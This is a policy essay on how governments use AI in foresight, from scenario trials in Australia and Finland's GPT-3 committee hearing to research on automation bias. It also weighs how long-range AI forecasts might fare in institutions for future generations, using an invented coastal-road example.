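| Clustering trends | The same government used AI to merge duplicate findings | Common |
| Drafting scenarios | The same government produced eight; OECD staff made quick ones for their own meetings | Common, usually with human checks |
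| Simulating reactions | Few clear cases | Mostly prototypes and proposals |
| Giving probabilities for distant events | None in the cases described here | Proposed |

Some scanning concerns the present more than the future. Pérez-Ortiz describes a programme that monitors the symptoms patients report in hospitals across the Australian state of Victoria. Within four months it had helped officials identify and deal with six public health problems. Such a warning is easier to act on than a forecast for 2045, because doctors can find out within days whether it was right by examining the patients.

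Simulation is much less established. *Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design* describes a prototype that researchers tried on three cases, in environmental, electoral and labour regulation. Mfondoum, Noubi Tchatchoua and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Strategy Planning Using AI*, propose a system to combine human planning with machine learning, but acknowledge that governments still need to test it.

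China may have put AI to a more ambitious use than drafting workshop scenarios. RealKM's *The march of "anticipatory governance"* (2025) summarises research from Trinity College Dublin on "city brains", large AI systems that process a city's data and generate projections of its future for planners. But the article is a reposted blog summary, so it is weak evidence of how much the projections influence decisions.

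Even among specialists, few teams have built AI into the whole foresight process. Most use it as a research assistant, some also use it to challenge their ideas, and very few have developed their own tools for each stage. Only 53 per cent of public servants thought they had the relevant skills, compared with 93 per cent of people in the private sector. Rules on confidential data can also stop government teams from giving a model their most useful documents.

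### What an Australian government saved

In the best-documented government trial, an Australian state used large language models to help generate scenarios. Picavet, Maroni and colleagues describe the trial in *Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, and Queensland University of Technology's summary, *Outsmarting uncertainty*, gives the main results. Staff hours fell by 60 to 70 per cent and costs by about 60 per cent. Merging findings that meant the same thing cut manual extraction work by 95 per cent. The team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

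If the cost figure covers the whole exercise, each scenario cost about a fifth as much as before. That saving could matter a lot to a small office such as the Welsh commissioner's.

The survey contains a much lower estimate, a speed-up of 10 to 15 per cent for teams that treat AI purely as a supplement. Both figures may be right, because the Australian team redesigned its process around the models, while a person who asks a chatbot to summarise a report still has to do the rest of the work. However, the team that ran the pilot had an interest in its success.

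All the results QUT lists measure effort, speed or quantity. A minister would also want to know whether the four extra scenarios revealed a danger not covered by the first four, or led anyone to change a plan. Finland's ministries already struggle to link their foresight to budgets, so they would gain little from twice as many scenarios.

QUT recommends that experts check the models' work and that staff be able to trace each insight to a source document. It also suggests using hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes present as fact, to find unusual scenarios. This is sensible enough for a scenario, which only has to be plausible and useful, but it would be dangerous in a forecast, because an invented fact could change the probability without anyone noticing.

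### Scenarios in minutes

Two OECD staff members tried a faster method, which they describe in the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*. Each had to prepare for a strategy meeting and had minutes for work that normally takes weeks. They spent about half that time deciding what the scenarios were for and listing the organisations and outside events that might matter. They then gave an AI model seven prompts.

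The first prompt supplied the background, and for the second the model had to list the organisation's main objectives. The next two covered changes among the organisation's partners and in the wider world that might disrupt those objectives. For the fifth, the model had to combine the changes into four contrasting stories. The last two were for questions that each story raised and a table comparing the stories. The staff members advised correcting the model after every answer.

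They thought the results could be good enough for informal discussion among colleagues who know that scenarios are fiction, but warned that the scenarios would need thorough review to meet the standards for an official publication. They were writing for experienced futurists, since a beginner might not notice when the model produced nonsense.

Their most interesting reservation is that scenarios made by humans have special value when the participants learn from making them. A civil servant who has spent a month arguing about Russia in 2045 will probably remember the argument when a related decision comes up, whereas one who receives four finished scenarios may not read past the summary. AI could therefore make scenarios cheaper while removing one of the few ways they influence officials.

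Surveyed experts were fairly optimistic that AI would lead decision-makers to use foresight more. Among those who used AI, 22 per cent expected a strongly positive effect, compared with 11 per cent of those who did not use it. But these experts supply foresight, so they are better placed to judge whether AI helps them write a report than whether a minister will act on it.

### GPT-3 at a Finnish committee hearing

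In April 2021 Finland's Committee for the Future questioned GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, at one of its meetings (Parliament of Finland, *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee*, 2021). The committee was preparing a statement on the European Union's foresight work and wanted to find out whether AI could supply views and arguments as human experts do.

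GPT-3 could only continue a piece of text, so it needed a prompt that made it respond as a witness. *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä* (Linturi, 2021) explains that Linturi and Maria Höyssä, an adviser to the committee, wrote descriptions of two characters, each with a sample answer. "Muskie" was a technology entrepreneur modelled on Elon Musk, and "Saara" was an environmental expert modelled on Greta Thunberg. The same model generated both characters' replies.

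Members had sent in questions asking whether technology would solve climate change if politicians did nothing, how much difference Finland could make, what the country would gain from the UN's sustainable development programme, how to reduce mental health problems and how to raise the birth rate. Linturi and Höyssä put versions of these questions to both characters before the meeting.

At the meeting, the committee asked mostly about poverty and unemployment. Members asked their questions aloud and later in a chat, and the committee's experts typed them on a shared screen. Saara's list of the causes of poverty in Finland was reasonable and included long-term unemployment, disability and single parenthood. Muskie's first answer introduced the character as the head of a start-up in Russia, then recommended that the government reduce unemployment and inequality. The committee finished by asking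 both characters about their weekend plans, to test how consistently they stayed in character.

The weaknesses are clearer in the practice conversations. The model's first answer to a question about how forestry could create jobs and help the climate was to export more forest products. When Linturi and Höyssä asked how this would affect biodiversity, its answer was that Finland and the EU must use fewer forest products. Its output also included the claim that renovating buildings could create more than 500,000 jobs, "nearly half of the workforce". Finland's workforce is about 2.7 million, so 500,000 jobs would be less than a fifth of it. Muskie's repeated answer on the birth rate was that the problem could not be solved.

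Linturi concluded that people can't rely on the information and conclusions from such conversations and must check them. He still thought the conversations could be useful before a hearing. Specialists often miss what lies outside their own field, and a few conversations with different AI characters could help a committee think of broader questions to ask the specialists.

The Committee for the Future made little use of GPT-3's answers. *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) reports the hearing as an experiment, puts the word "consulted" in quotation marks, and does not include GPT-3 in its list of experts. It concludes that AI characters can argue like people with different attitudes, but does not use GPT-3's views on poverty as evidence. Reports that an AI appeared as a witness are therefore accurate, but it would be wrong to infer that the model advised parliament in any important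 sense.

The hearing is still informative because it showed how easily the questioner could change the advice. In a later statement published by the Parliament of Finland (2021), Linturi said the most important result was that a user could steer GPT-3 to answer like a nature activist or like a captain of industry. Today's models are far more capable and make fewer crude mistakes, but people can still ask them to take a role, and a politician who dislikes one answer can rephrase the question.

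### From an AI witness to an AI-assisted ranking

Experts who spoke to the committee in 2021 suggested five ways AI could help with foresight. It could find early signs of change in sources such as patent databases, group them, condense many possible combinations of events into a few scenarios, monitor whether a scenario is starting to come true, and prompt people with unexpected connections. By 2025 the first three were ordinary practice among surveyed foresight experts. The survey had no separate category for monitoring scenarios, which would be especially useful for checking long-range advice.

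The committee also planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. In 2022 it published *AI solutions now and in the future*, a book by human researchers (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022), with the GPT-3 conversations reprinted at the back. That year it also hosted a meeting of future committees from other parliaments. At the meeting, GPT-3 wrote a speech, a second AI product illustrated it and a third provided a talking head to deliver it (Linturi, 2022, *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*).

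EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight* describes a later pilot that applied generative AI to the committee's method for ranking technologies, partly to make the method less laborious. The pilot covered only humanoid robots. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This makes the model's claims easier to trace, but the model can still misinterpret the documents. The resulting report, *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025), led to the committee's 2026 ranking.

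Over five years, the committee went from a demonstration with no consequences to a trial on one subject and then to a full ranking, which is a sensible sequence for a parliament to follow.

### Why official AI forecasts for 2045 are hard to find

None of the public bodies in these cases relied on an AI-generated probability for an event more than about five years away. Pennsylvania lawmakers came closest to asking for one. At a state House hearing, they asked ChatGPT what percentage of American jobs would involve AI in five years, according to GovTech. Someone could check the answer after defining what it means for a job to "involve" AI. But they asked for a percentage of jobs, not a probability, and asking a question at a hearing falls well short of basing a policy on the answer.

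Official foresight teams usually avoid giving probabilities in their own work, so they are unlikely to ask a model for them. This probably explains the gap better than any doubt about AI. *Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026 by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, presents four scenarios for AI with the warning that they are "not predictions or forecasts". The British government's AI scenarios have no probabilities either, and Estonia's Foresight Centre avoids predictions on principle.

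The reluctance also has a respectable technical reason. An expert told the Finnish committee in 2021 that most foresight methods are qualitative because, over long periods, it becomes harder to identify what will influence the outcome and to model how the influences interact. AI systems have since matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions. That makes the reluctance harder to defend for forecasts of the next year or two, but it does not solve the problem for forecasts of 2045.

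A study the Finnish committee commissioned in 2020 found that Finnish and international foresight reports had anticipated pandemics and large data breaches, but had often failed to reach people who could use them or to lead to action. This suggests that a shortage of foresight reports was not the main difficulty.

### When people accept a machine's mistakes

If officials did receive such forecasts, they might trust them too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and a medical trial shows how it can happen with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors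 scored 73 per cent on average, and the others scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so a short course may not be enough to protect civil servants from bad advice. The trial was small, though, and it did not test whether a human colleague who made the same mistakes would have misled the doctors as much.

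The most relevant experiments with public servants compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made a personnel decision about teachers after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the studies. The third study is the most important here because its participants were civil servants.

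These findings are consistent with the medical trial, because people can follow bad advice from a machine and be just as willing to follow bad advice from an expert. The comparison with human advisers is more useful to a government choosing between an AI forecaster and a human one, but the trial matters more when a government is deciding how carefully to check the forecasts.

Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. Many government foresight teams now have roughly the level of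 knowledge at which people might rely on AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and officials may behave differently.

### When one mistake is enough

People can also trust a machine too little after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They were more tolerant of similar mistakes made by people.

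The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Finance ministries might well be more comfortable with an AI forecast that their economists could adjust slightly. But a series of small changes, all in the direction the minister prefers, could add up to the optimism that fiscal councils were supposed to prevent.

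Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people usually gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. One experiment also tested people who worked in American national security and made forecasts regularly. They gave the advice little weight and were less accurate as a result. This is one of the closest parallels to an official who receives an AI forecast, and it suggests that experience can lead people to ignore good advice.

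*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer experiment that gives some reason for optimism about language models. The researchers asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions, some with help from an AI assistant. Pérez-Ortiz cites the main result, a 23 per cent improvement in accuracy. But a second assistant, deliberately built to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened, helped people about as much as the first. The conversation itself may have made people think harder, which would be useful, but the result also means that users can't conclude an AI adviser's forecasts are sound just because they find it helpful.

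### When officials choose the advice they like

Selective adherence means following advice only when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found some evidence of it in their second study. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody can test it by rerunning the study without the scandal. If they are right, the result may reflect conditions in the Netherlands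 at the time more than how civil servants behave in general.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations more when these fitted their own professional judgement. Explaining how the system had reached a recommendation made no measurable difference to their trust.

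This helps when an experienced officer rejects a recommendation that makes no sense. But advice that people follow only when they already agree with it changes very few decisions. The result also casts doubt on a popular proposal to make AI forecasts persuasive by publishing the reasoning with the number.

Politicians seem at least as prone to this. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish local politicians to interpret performance information on public and private service providers. The politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation. Giving them more evidence made their prior attitudes matter more, contrary to what the researchers expected. The study did not involve AI, but an AI service that could give a minister 50 supporting analyses in an afternoon would easily reproduce this problem.

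### Why a thirty-year question is different

Nearly all these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn. A doctor can find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a civil servant with a forecast for 2056 will probably have retired before the outcome is known. The usual ways people learn whether to trust an adviser therefore work badly for long-range forecasts, and it is hard to tell which of the experimental results would apply to them.

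Automation bias could be stronger with long-range forecasts, because officials cannot check a forecast for 2056 against their own experience, as the police officers could with a recommendation. An official with no firm opinion might accept the model's figure because there is nothing else to put in the report. Other departments might then copy the figure, giving it more authority even if the first official had regarded it as a rough guess.

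Selective adherence could also be stronger, and this seems the greater danger for a long-range forecast. An adviser's record gives officials a reason to accept news they dislike. Without a record, a minister who opposes a flood barrier can argue that the model is unproven, while a minister who wants the barrier can cite the same forecast with confidence. The Finnish hearing points to another possibility, that each minister could keep asking the model until it gave a suitable answer. This would be harder if someone independent had to write the questions and publish all the answers.

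Distrust after a visible error could matter even for forecasts that can't be checked for decades, because people may treat a revised forecast as an admission of error. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that the Atlantic currents will collapse by 2045, and a year later a newer model gives 15 per cent. The change may be a proper response to new evidence, but it will look like a mistake to a minister who has just defended spending based on the first figure, and the minister's opponents will describe it as one.

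The experiments also differ from government in their setting. Participants mostly decided alone, within minutes, and faced few consequences. A thirty-year policy passes through departments, committees and a cabinet over months or years. This gives people more chances to catch the kind of planted error that misled the doctors. It also gives every department that would lose money a chance to challenge the forecast, which it can do simply by pointing out that the forecast is undeniably uncertain.

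A better experiment would give real officials a forecast about the 2050s, varying whether it came from a model or a human panel and whether it supported a policy their government favoured. The researchers could measure whether the forecast changed how the officials divided a budget, though they could not score the officials' accuracy. They could also return a year later with a revised figure and see who still used the forecast.

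## What the record predicts for AI forecasts, and where the comparison fails

Suppose a public agency plans a coastal road, and an AI model gives a 40 per cent chance that flooding and erosion will have made it unusable by 2055. The coastal road would cost £100 million. An inland route would cost £130 million but would be safe from the sea. If the coastal road failed, somebody would have to build the inland one anyway. The agency prefers the coastal road, and so does the minister who promised it to voters.

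This invented case has the features that make long-range advice hard to act on. Nobody can judge the accuracy of the forecast for 29 years, unless the road fails early, and the extra £30 million comes out of this decade's budget. How the government uses the forecast depends largely on the procedure for handling it.

### The coastal road under four procedures

In Wales, a council planning the road would have to take account of the long term, but no rule would require it to ask for a forecast or read this one. The Commissioner might hear of the plan late, since public bodies need not involve the office when they draft their objectives. If the Commissioner did find out, and had the money for a section 20 review, they could use it to recommend the inland route. The council could still build the coastal road and publish its reasons, which might be that the road will more likely than not survive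 and that residents need it now. The Commissioner has no formal way to follow up a review, though Howe asked the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee for one, among other changes. Minutes showing that officials had discussed the forecast might help the council in court.

A country with a coast could copy the procedure that landlocked Hungary used before 2012. A resident would complain, and the commissioner would investigate whether the permit broke the law. The 40 per cent figure would be of limited use, because the office dealt mostly with harm to the environment, and a road lost to the sea is mainly a waste of public money. A forecast that the road's sea wall would destroy a protected marsh would be much more useful. The commissioner could then suspend the permit or go to court. This is formally the strongest of the four procedures, but Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy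 of offices for future generations*, reports that Fülöp never used the power to suspend decisions. The office had too few staff to sustain it, and Fülöp thought that using it would turn an overseer into a governing body.

In Finland, the official documents would probably mention neither the number nor the road. The Report on the Future covers the whole country over decades, so the ministries might mention coastal transport as one of many things at risk from the sea. The Committee for the Future could hear experts and propose that parliament require the government to consider erosion in transport planning. Parliament might well agree, since the requirement would not name a road. Other committees would handle the money for the road.

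The British Budget forecast would include the cost of building the road but not the cost of losing it, because it covers only about five years. But a government could apply the same procedure to roads. The transport ministry would then need an official estimate of how long the road would last to complete its case for building it, and would have to use the independent figure or explain publicly why it preferred another. This gives the forecast by far the best chance of affecting the choice of route, but it also gives the ministry the strongest reason to influence the figure. Under the weaker European arrangement, in which a ministry writes the forecast and a council endorses it, the ministry might propose 20 per cent, and the council would have to decide whether that was implausible or only optimistic.

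The older cases support five predictions about what governments will do with forecasts like this one. The cases are few and several support more than one prediction, so each prediction needs an observation that would show it wrong.

### Prediction 1: without a duty to respond, officials will hear forecasts but seldom follow them

Getting decision-makers to use long-range advice is harder than getting it to them. Finnish ministries produce hundreds of pages of such advice and then leave it out of their financial planning, and only about a tenth of Estonia's members of parliament take an active interest in the parliament's own Foresight Centre.

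Advice seems to have more influence when governments have to respond to it. Averchenkova and colleagues cite research, some of it Averchenkova's own, that credits statutory climate advisers such as the UK's Climate Change Committee with bringing long-term considerations into decisions. They suggest that governments should have to consider advice at critical stages of a policy and explain publicly when they don't follow it. The stage matters a lot, because even an excellent reply to advice about the coastal road is of little use once construction has started.

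The US Office of Technology Assessment is the strongest counterexample. Congress had no general duty to answer its reports, but John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* cites an analysis that credits its studies of synthetic fuels in the 1980s with helping to save about $60 billion, and a 1990 survey in which 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful. Even a small share of that saving would make up for many ignored reports. But congressional committees could request the office's studies, so the prediction may apply mainly to forecasts that nobody in power requested.

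A government could test this prediction by introducing a duty to respond in half of its departments first. The prediction would be wrong if the other departments changed their plans just as often after unwelcome forecasts.

### Prediction 2: forecasts that block projects will bring attacks on the forecaster's funding or mandate

Hungary's fiscal council lost nearly all its money soon after it criticised the new government's budget. Shoham, who could delay bills in Israel, later wrote that criticism of the commission grew as more people heard what it had to say. Hungary's future generations commissioner may be a similar case. Smith writes that the office had clashed with financially important supporters of the government, which makes it more likely that its obstruction contributed to the 2011 merger, alongside the wider centralisation.

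The best counterexample is another road project, the M4 relief road, which was planned at a cost of £1.4 billion. Howe opposed it, and her office kept its powers after ministers cancelled the project. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, the First Minister publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental in the decision. But the First Minister agreed with Howe's advice, and so had no reason to punish her office for giving it.

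Wales may soon provide a better test, because Walker has criticised the new government's M4 plans and the government has promised to review the Act. If the Commissioner helps to stop a road that ministers want, and the office still has the same powers and at least as much money after the next election, that would count against the prediction. A few such cases in different countries would refute it.

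The minister who wanted the coastal road could weaken the forecasting service without closing it, by limiting its remit to the next five years.

### Prediction 3: control over questions and publication will matter more than accuracy

The agency could ask the model a second question, whether the coastal road will still be open ten years after it is built, and receive a forecast of 97 per cent. Both forecasts may be perfectly calibrated, so a minister who chooses the second question and publishes only that answer can defend the road with an accurate forecast.

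In 2021, Finland's Committee for the Future saw that changing the prompt easily altered GPT-3's advice. A British chancellor has less room to alter official forecasts in this way because they follow fixed rules. Those forecasts carry authority even though they are not clearly more accurate than others. John and MacAskill would let government research institutes set their own agenda, and suggest that professional associations, rather than politicians, could select the researchers.

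Two findings support a good objection to this prediction, though neither shows that accuracy matters more than control over the questions. Finland's committee chooses most of its own subjects and publishes long reports on them, yet its direct effects on policy are modest. Control over the questions is evidently not enough, but the committee also makes few forecasts that anyone could score. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes, so accuracy also matters to individual users. Those people, however, had no say over the questions.

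Researchers could test this prediction by comparing a very accurate forecasting service that answers only ministers' questions with a less accurate one that chooses its own questions and publishes every answer. The prediction would be wrong if ministers changed more of their announced plans in response to the more accurate service.

### Prediction 4: use will fade when governments change, unless budgets or law-making depend on the forecasts

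A new government has little reason to keep listening to its predecessor's adviser. An interviewee told Koskimaa and Raunio that incoming governments in Sweden have usually stopped earlier foresight projects and spent the money elsewhere. The British Treasury, by contrast, needs the OBR's forecast whoever is in charge.

Voters may also respond better to binding rules than to independent advisers. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, describes survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews on support for long-term investments. Unlike binding politicians to rules, handing authority to an independent body had no observable effect on that support, probably because people could not tell what the officials wanted.

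The Finnish committee is hard to reconcile with the prediction. It has outlasted every government since 1993 without power over bills or budgets. It has also had influence through its members. Jyrki Katainen, a former chair, and Juha Sipilä, a former member, both became prime minister, and Koskimaa and Raunio report that they continued to promote themes they had learned about on the committee. An AI forecasting service could copy the committee's cross-party ownership, but it would have no members who might become prime minister. Hungary's fiscal council shows that a link to the budget does not guarantee lasting influence either.

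If the prediction is right, the next government will forget a 2027 forecast about the coastal road unless the forecast has entered the official calculation of the road's costs. The prediction would be wrong if ministers consulted forecasting services outside the budget and legislative process as often after two changes of governing party as they did before. The test has to count consultations because a service can survive for years after ministers stop reading its work.

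### Prediction 5: officials will cite the forecasts that support their existing plans

Dutch police officers were more likely to follow a recommendation that fitted their own judgement, and Danish politicians misread figures that conflicted with their views. The Welsh Act has worked partly by helping staff who already agreed with its aims, with good results. A person who had worked in an office for future generations told Averchenkova and colleagues about looking for "frustrated champions", staff who had long wanted to do things better. The Act gave them "a tool or a piece of law that they could wave". One director of estates redesigned the purchasing rules for an office move so that all the furniture was recycled.

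An engineer who had always preferred the inland route would use the 40 per cent forecast in the same way. The minister would reply, just as accurately, that the same forecast gives the coastal road a 60 per cent chance of lasting.

The strongest contrary evidence is the study in which Dutch civil servants saw predictions about teachers and did not favour the ones that matched a stereotype. The childcare benefits scandal may have made them unusually careful, but the study was larger than the one with police officers.

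To test this prediction, a government would have to register every forecast question before anyone saw the answer. The prediction would fail if officials then cited unwelcome forecasts about as often as welcome ones, without a rule requiring it. Counting only published forecasts would not work, because officials might never publish the unwelcome ones.

### Cheap forecasts and quiet replacements

All five predictions treat an AI forecaster as a new kind of commissioner or council. There are good reasons to think this is a mistake.

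The older bodies had little direct competition. The Knesset could not order a second commissioner with a more favourable opinion, but a minister can request many AI forecasts and choose among them. Suppose a hundred equally good models produce forecasts that are normally distributed around 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the minister consults ten of them and publishes only the lowest forecast, it will average about 25 per cent. The lowest of all hundred will average about 15 per cent. The minister could do this without attacking anybody's funding, and each forecast would still be that model's best estimate.

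This seriously weakens the prediction that forecasters will come under attack, and it makes selective citation even more likely. But cheap forecasts also help the minister's opponents. Residents could put the same question to the same models and publish the average, whereas no local group could reproduce the work of the OBR's 52 staff. If the government had to publish the exact question and the information it gave the model, a hand-picked figure would be fairly easy to expose.

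A government can also replace an AI supplier without attracting much attention. Hungary had to change its laws to weaken its commissioner and its fiscal council, and both protested in public. Even Israel's empty post was visible. By contrast, an official could let a model's contract expire, move to a newer version or change the standing instructions. Each of these can be reasonable, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was a reprisal. If governments do punish AI forecasters, the punishment may not resemble the open attacks on institutions in the record. Anyone testing the prediction would need access to contracts and instructions as well as budgets.

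### A forecaster with a record, and one that nobody appointed

Commissioners and committees have never been able to show that they were good at predicting anything. AI forecasters can build a record on short-range questions within months, and the best already match the best human forecasters, so a minister might reasonably take them more seriously than ministers ever took a commissioner. Psychological research by Shane Frederick, cited by González-Ricoy, offers some support for this idea. Frederick found that people value future lives less than present ones, largely because they are uncertain whether future people will exist or will benefit. When he controlled for this uncertainty, the difference disappeared. If ministers are similar, credible forecasts could change more decisions than the record of commissioners and committees suggests.

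Fiscal councils do have records that people can check, but none has been clearly much more accurate than its rivals, so their history doesn't show how a government would treat an adviser with that advantage. The prediction that control matters more than accuracy is therefore less certain for AI than for the older bodies. The coastal road is still a hard case, because an AI's accuracy on questions about next spring is only weak evidence that its forecasts for 2055 are accurate.

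AI may also gain influence without anyone deciding to give it any. Pérez-Ortiz cites a British government report from 2024 in which 37 per cent of departments were using AI and another 37 per cent were piloting or planning it. One British tool, Redbox, helps with ministers' paperwork. A civil servant might ask an assistant like this to draft a two-page briefing on the coastal road, and the draft might describe the inland route as safer in the long run. If the civil servant left that sentence in because it seemed sensible, the minister would read it as the department's view.

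No one in this story has a duty to respond, because no one knows that any advice was given. The usual steps of hearing, answering and following advice do not describe it well. If this became common, AI could shape decisions without a mandate, contrary to the first prediction. It would probably keep doing so after an election, contrary to the fourth, because civil servants would still have the same software and habits.

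This is probably the strongest argument against the comparison, but there is still little evidence for it. The British figures show that departments use AI, but they don't show whether its drafts change what ministers decide. Researchers could test this by giving officials drafts that differ only in how they describe the long-term risk, then comparing the recommendations that reach the minister.

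### Knowing the future and speaking for future people

A forecaster claims to know something about the future, but a future generations commissioner also claims to speak for the people who will live in it. The coastal road example shows the difference, because the same 40 per cent forecast can support either route.

If the agency treats a pound spent in 2055 like a pound spent today, the coastal road is expected to cost £100 million plus 40 per cent of £130 million, or £152 million, so the inland route is cheaper at £130 million. But many governments discount future costs. At 3.5 per cent a year, £130 million in 2055 counts as about £48 million today. The expected cost of the coastal road then falls to about £119 million, which makes it cheaper than the inland route.

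| How the agency counts costs in 2055 | Expected cost of the coastal road | Cheaper route at 40% | Risk above which the inland route is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as costs today | £152 million | Inland | 23% |
| Discounted by 3.5% a year | £119 million | Coastal | 63% |

The model doesn't determine which row is right. González-Ricoy notes that discounting may be justified if people in the future will be richer, or if the money could earn a good return elsewhere in the meantime. John and MacAskill reject discounting an effect merely because it is distant in time. Their view still permits discounting for the other two reasons, so they might disagree with a finance ministry less than it seems. A better forecast would end the argument only if it were below 23 per cent or above 63 per cent. A minister could easily get a figure below 23 per cent by publishing the lowest of a hundred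 forecasts.

John and MacAskill propose that research institutes supply information about the future, and that a separate "futures assembly" advise on what the country owes to future generations. The assembly would have 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, serving for about two years. This division is sensible, but it can't be complete, because choosing what to forecast already reflects a view about what will matter to people in 2055. For example, somebody has to decide that a model should forecast whether a road will be usable, and not whether the nearby village will still have a school.

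### Who may speak for people not yet born

The philosophical debate about future generations institutions is mostly about their claim to speak for future people. One puzzle is whether present decisions can wrong future people at all, because, as *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains, those decisions also affect who is born. The coastal road would change where people live and whom they meet, so some of the people alive in 2055 would never have existed if the agency had built inland. It is hard to argue that the road made those people worse off. One reply is that rights can belong to future people as a class, whoever they turn out to be. Smith thinks the puzzle matters little in practical politics, where people argue about whose judgement to trust. The puzzle does not affect the forecast, since the chance that the sea will close the road does not depend on what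 rights future people have.

A more practical objection is that future people cannot appoint a representative or dismiss a bad one. Shoham met this objection in the Knesset, where some religiously orthodox politicians suspected a secular bias. The philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries compare this to treating an unconscious patient. A doctor may act without consent if the treatment serves the patient's interests, and an institution might likewise be legitimate if it really protects future people. The analogy is helpful, but unlike a patient who may wake up and complain, people in 2055 can do nothing about a commissioner who left office in 2030.

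The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that spokespeople for future generations will pursue their own aims in the name of people who can't contradict them. A model that only estimates how long a road will last doesn't represent anyone, so it needs no authorisation from future people. But Karnein's worry applies to whoever chooses the model and the question. A minister could present a political preference as a neutral forecast, and it could be decades before anyone could check it.

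Future people will also disagree among themselves. In 2055 some residents may be glad that the coastal road served them for 25 years, while others will resent paying for its replacement. Smith quotes the political theorist Simon Caney's warning that lumping future people together "tolerates outcomes in which some lead appalling lives". Karnein suggests appointing several commissioners, perhaps one each for the near, medium and distant future. An AI that recommends building inland has to choose between these groups, which it could avoid by giving only a probability. Several models would be a poor substitute for several commissioners, because models trained on much the same text may share assumptions.

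Some democrats object to any unelected body that constrains elected ones. Smith replies, following the French political theorist Pierre Rosanvallon, that an office created by parliament gets its legitimacy from parliament, which can always abolish it. An AI forecast would face the same objection once a minister had to use it, as under the fiscal-council procedure. González-Ricoy argues that even purely advisory bodies face it, since they can exceed their remit or waste public money. He suggests narrow mandates and close monitoring, but admits that these reduce the independence and flexibility that make such bodies useful. These limits should matter less for a forecasting model, which loses little by answering only a fixed list of questions. González-Ricoy adds that existing arrangements need justifying too. For example, an agency that ignores a 40 per cent risk is also making a decision for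 people in 2055.

Those who want stronger institutions disagree about where to put them. Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, would reform how legislatures make and examine policy. Koskimaa and Raunio describe part of his proposal as an expanded Finnish system, in which a committee for the future would examine every policy initiative before parliament. Caney would also hold a "visions for the future day", when opposition parties and the public could comment. Smith prefers to bring randomly chosen citizens into the work of independent offices, partly in answer to Jonathan Boston's warning that such offices risk having "few friends and defenders" while making enemies of everyone who benefits from present policy. John and MacAskill think that bodies with a veto are currently too partisan to survive an election, so they would start with advisory ones. In the long run they would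 consider a second chamber of parliament for future generations, whose members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out decades later.

A forecast could be useful in all of these designs, because in each of them people weigh the costs. Members of Caney's committee or Smith's citizens' panel could receive the 40 per cent figure and argue about whether £30 million is too much to pay for a safer road. A government could borrow the pension idea and hold back part of an AI supplier's fee until 2055, although the supplier may no longer exist by then. Boston's warning may apply less to AI than to a commissioner, since officials who use a model every day would notice if it disappeared. But they would defend the model because it is convenient, and might not mind if it stopped producing forecasts that ministers disliked.

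The objections all apply again if a government asks the model what people in 2055 would want. The model would be doing a commissioner's job without being appointed or accountable to parliament. It would also be easier to steer, because a minister could get it to answer as a resident of 2055 who was grateful for the coastal road just by asking.
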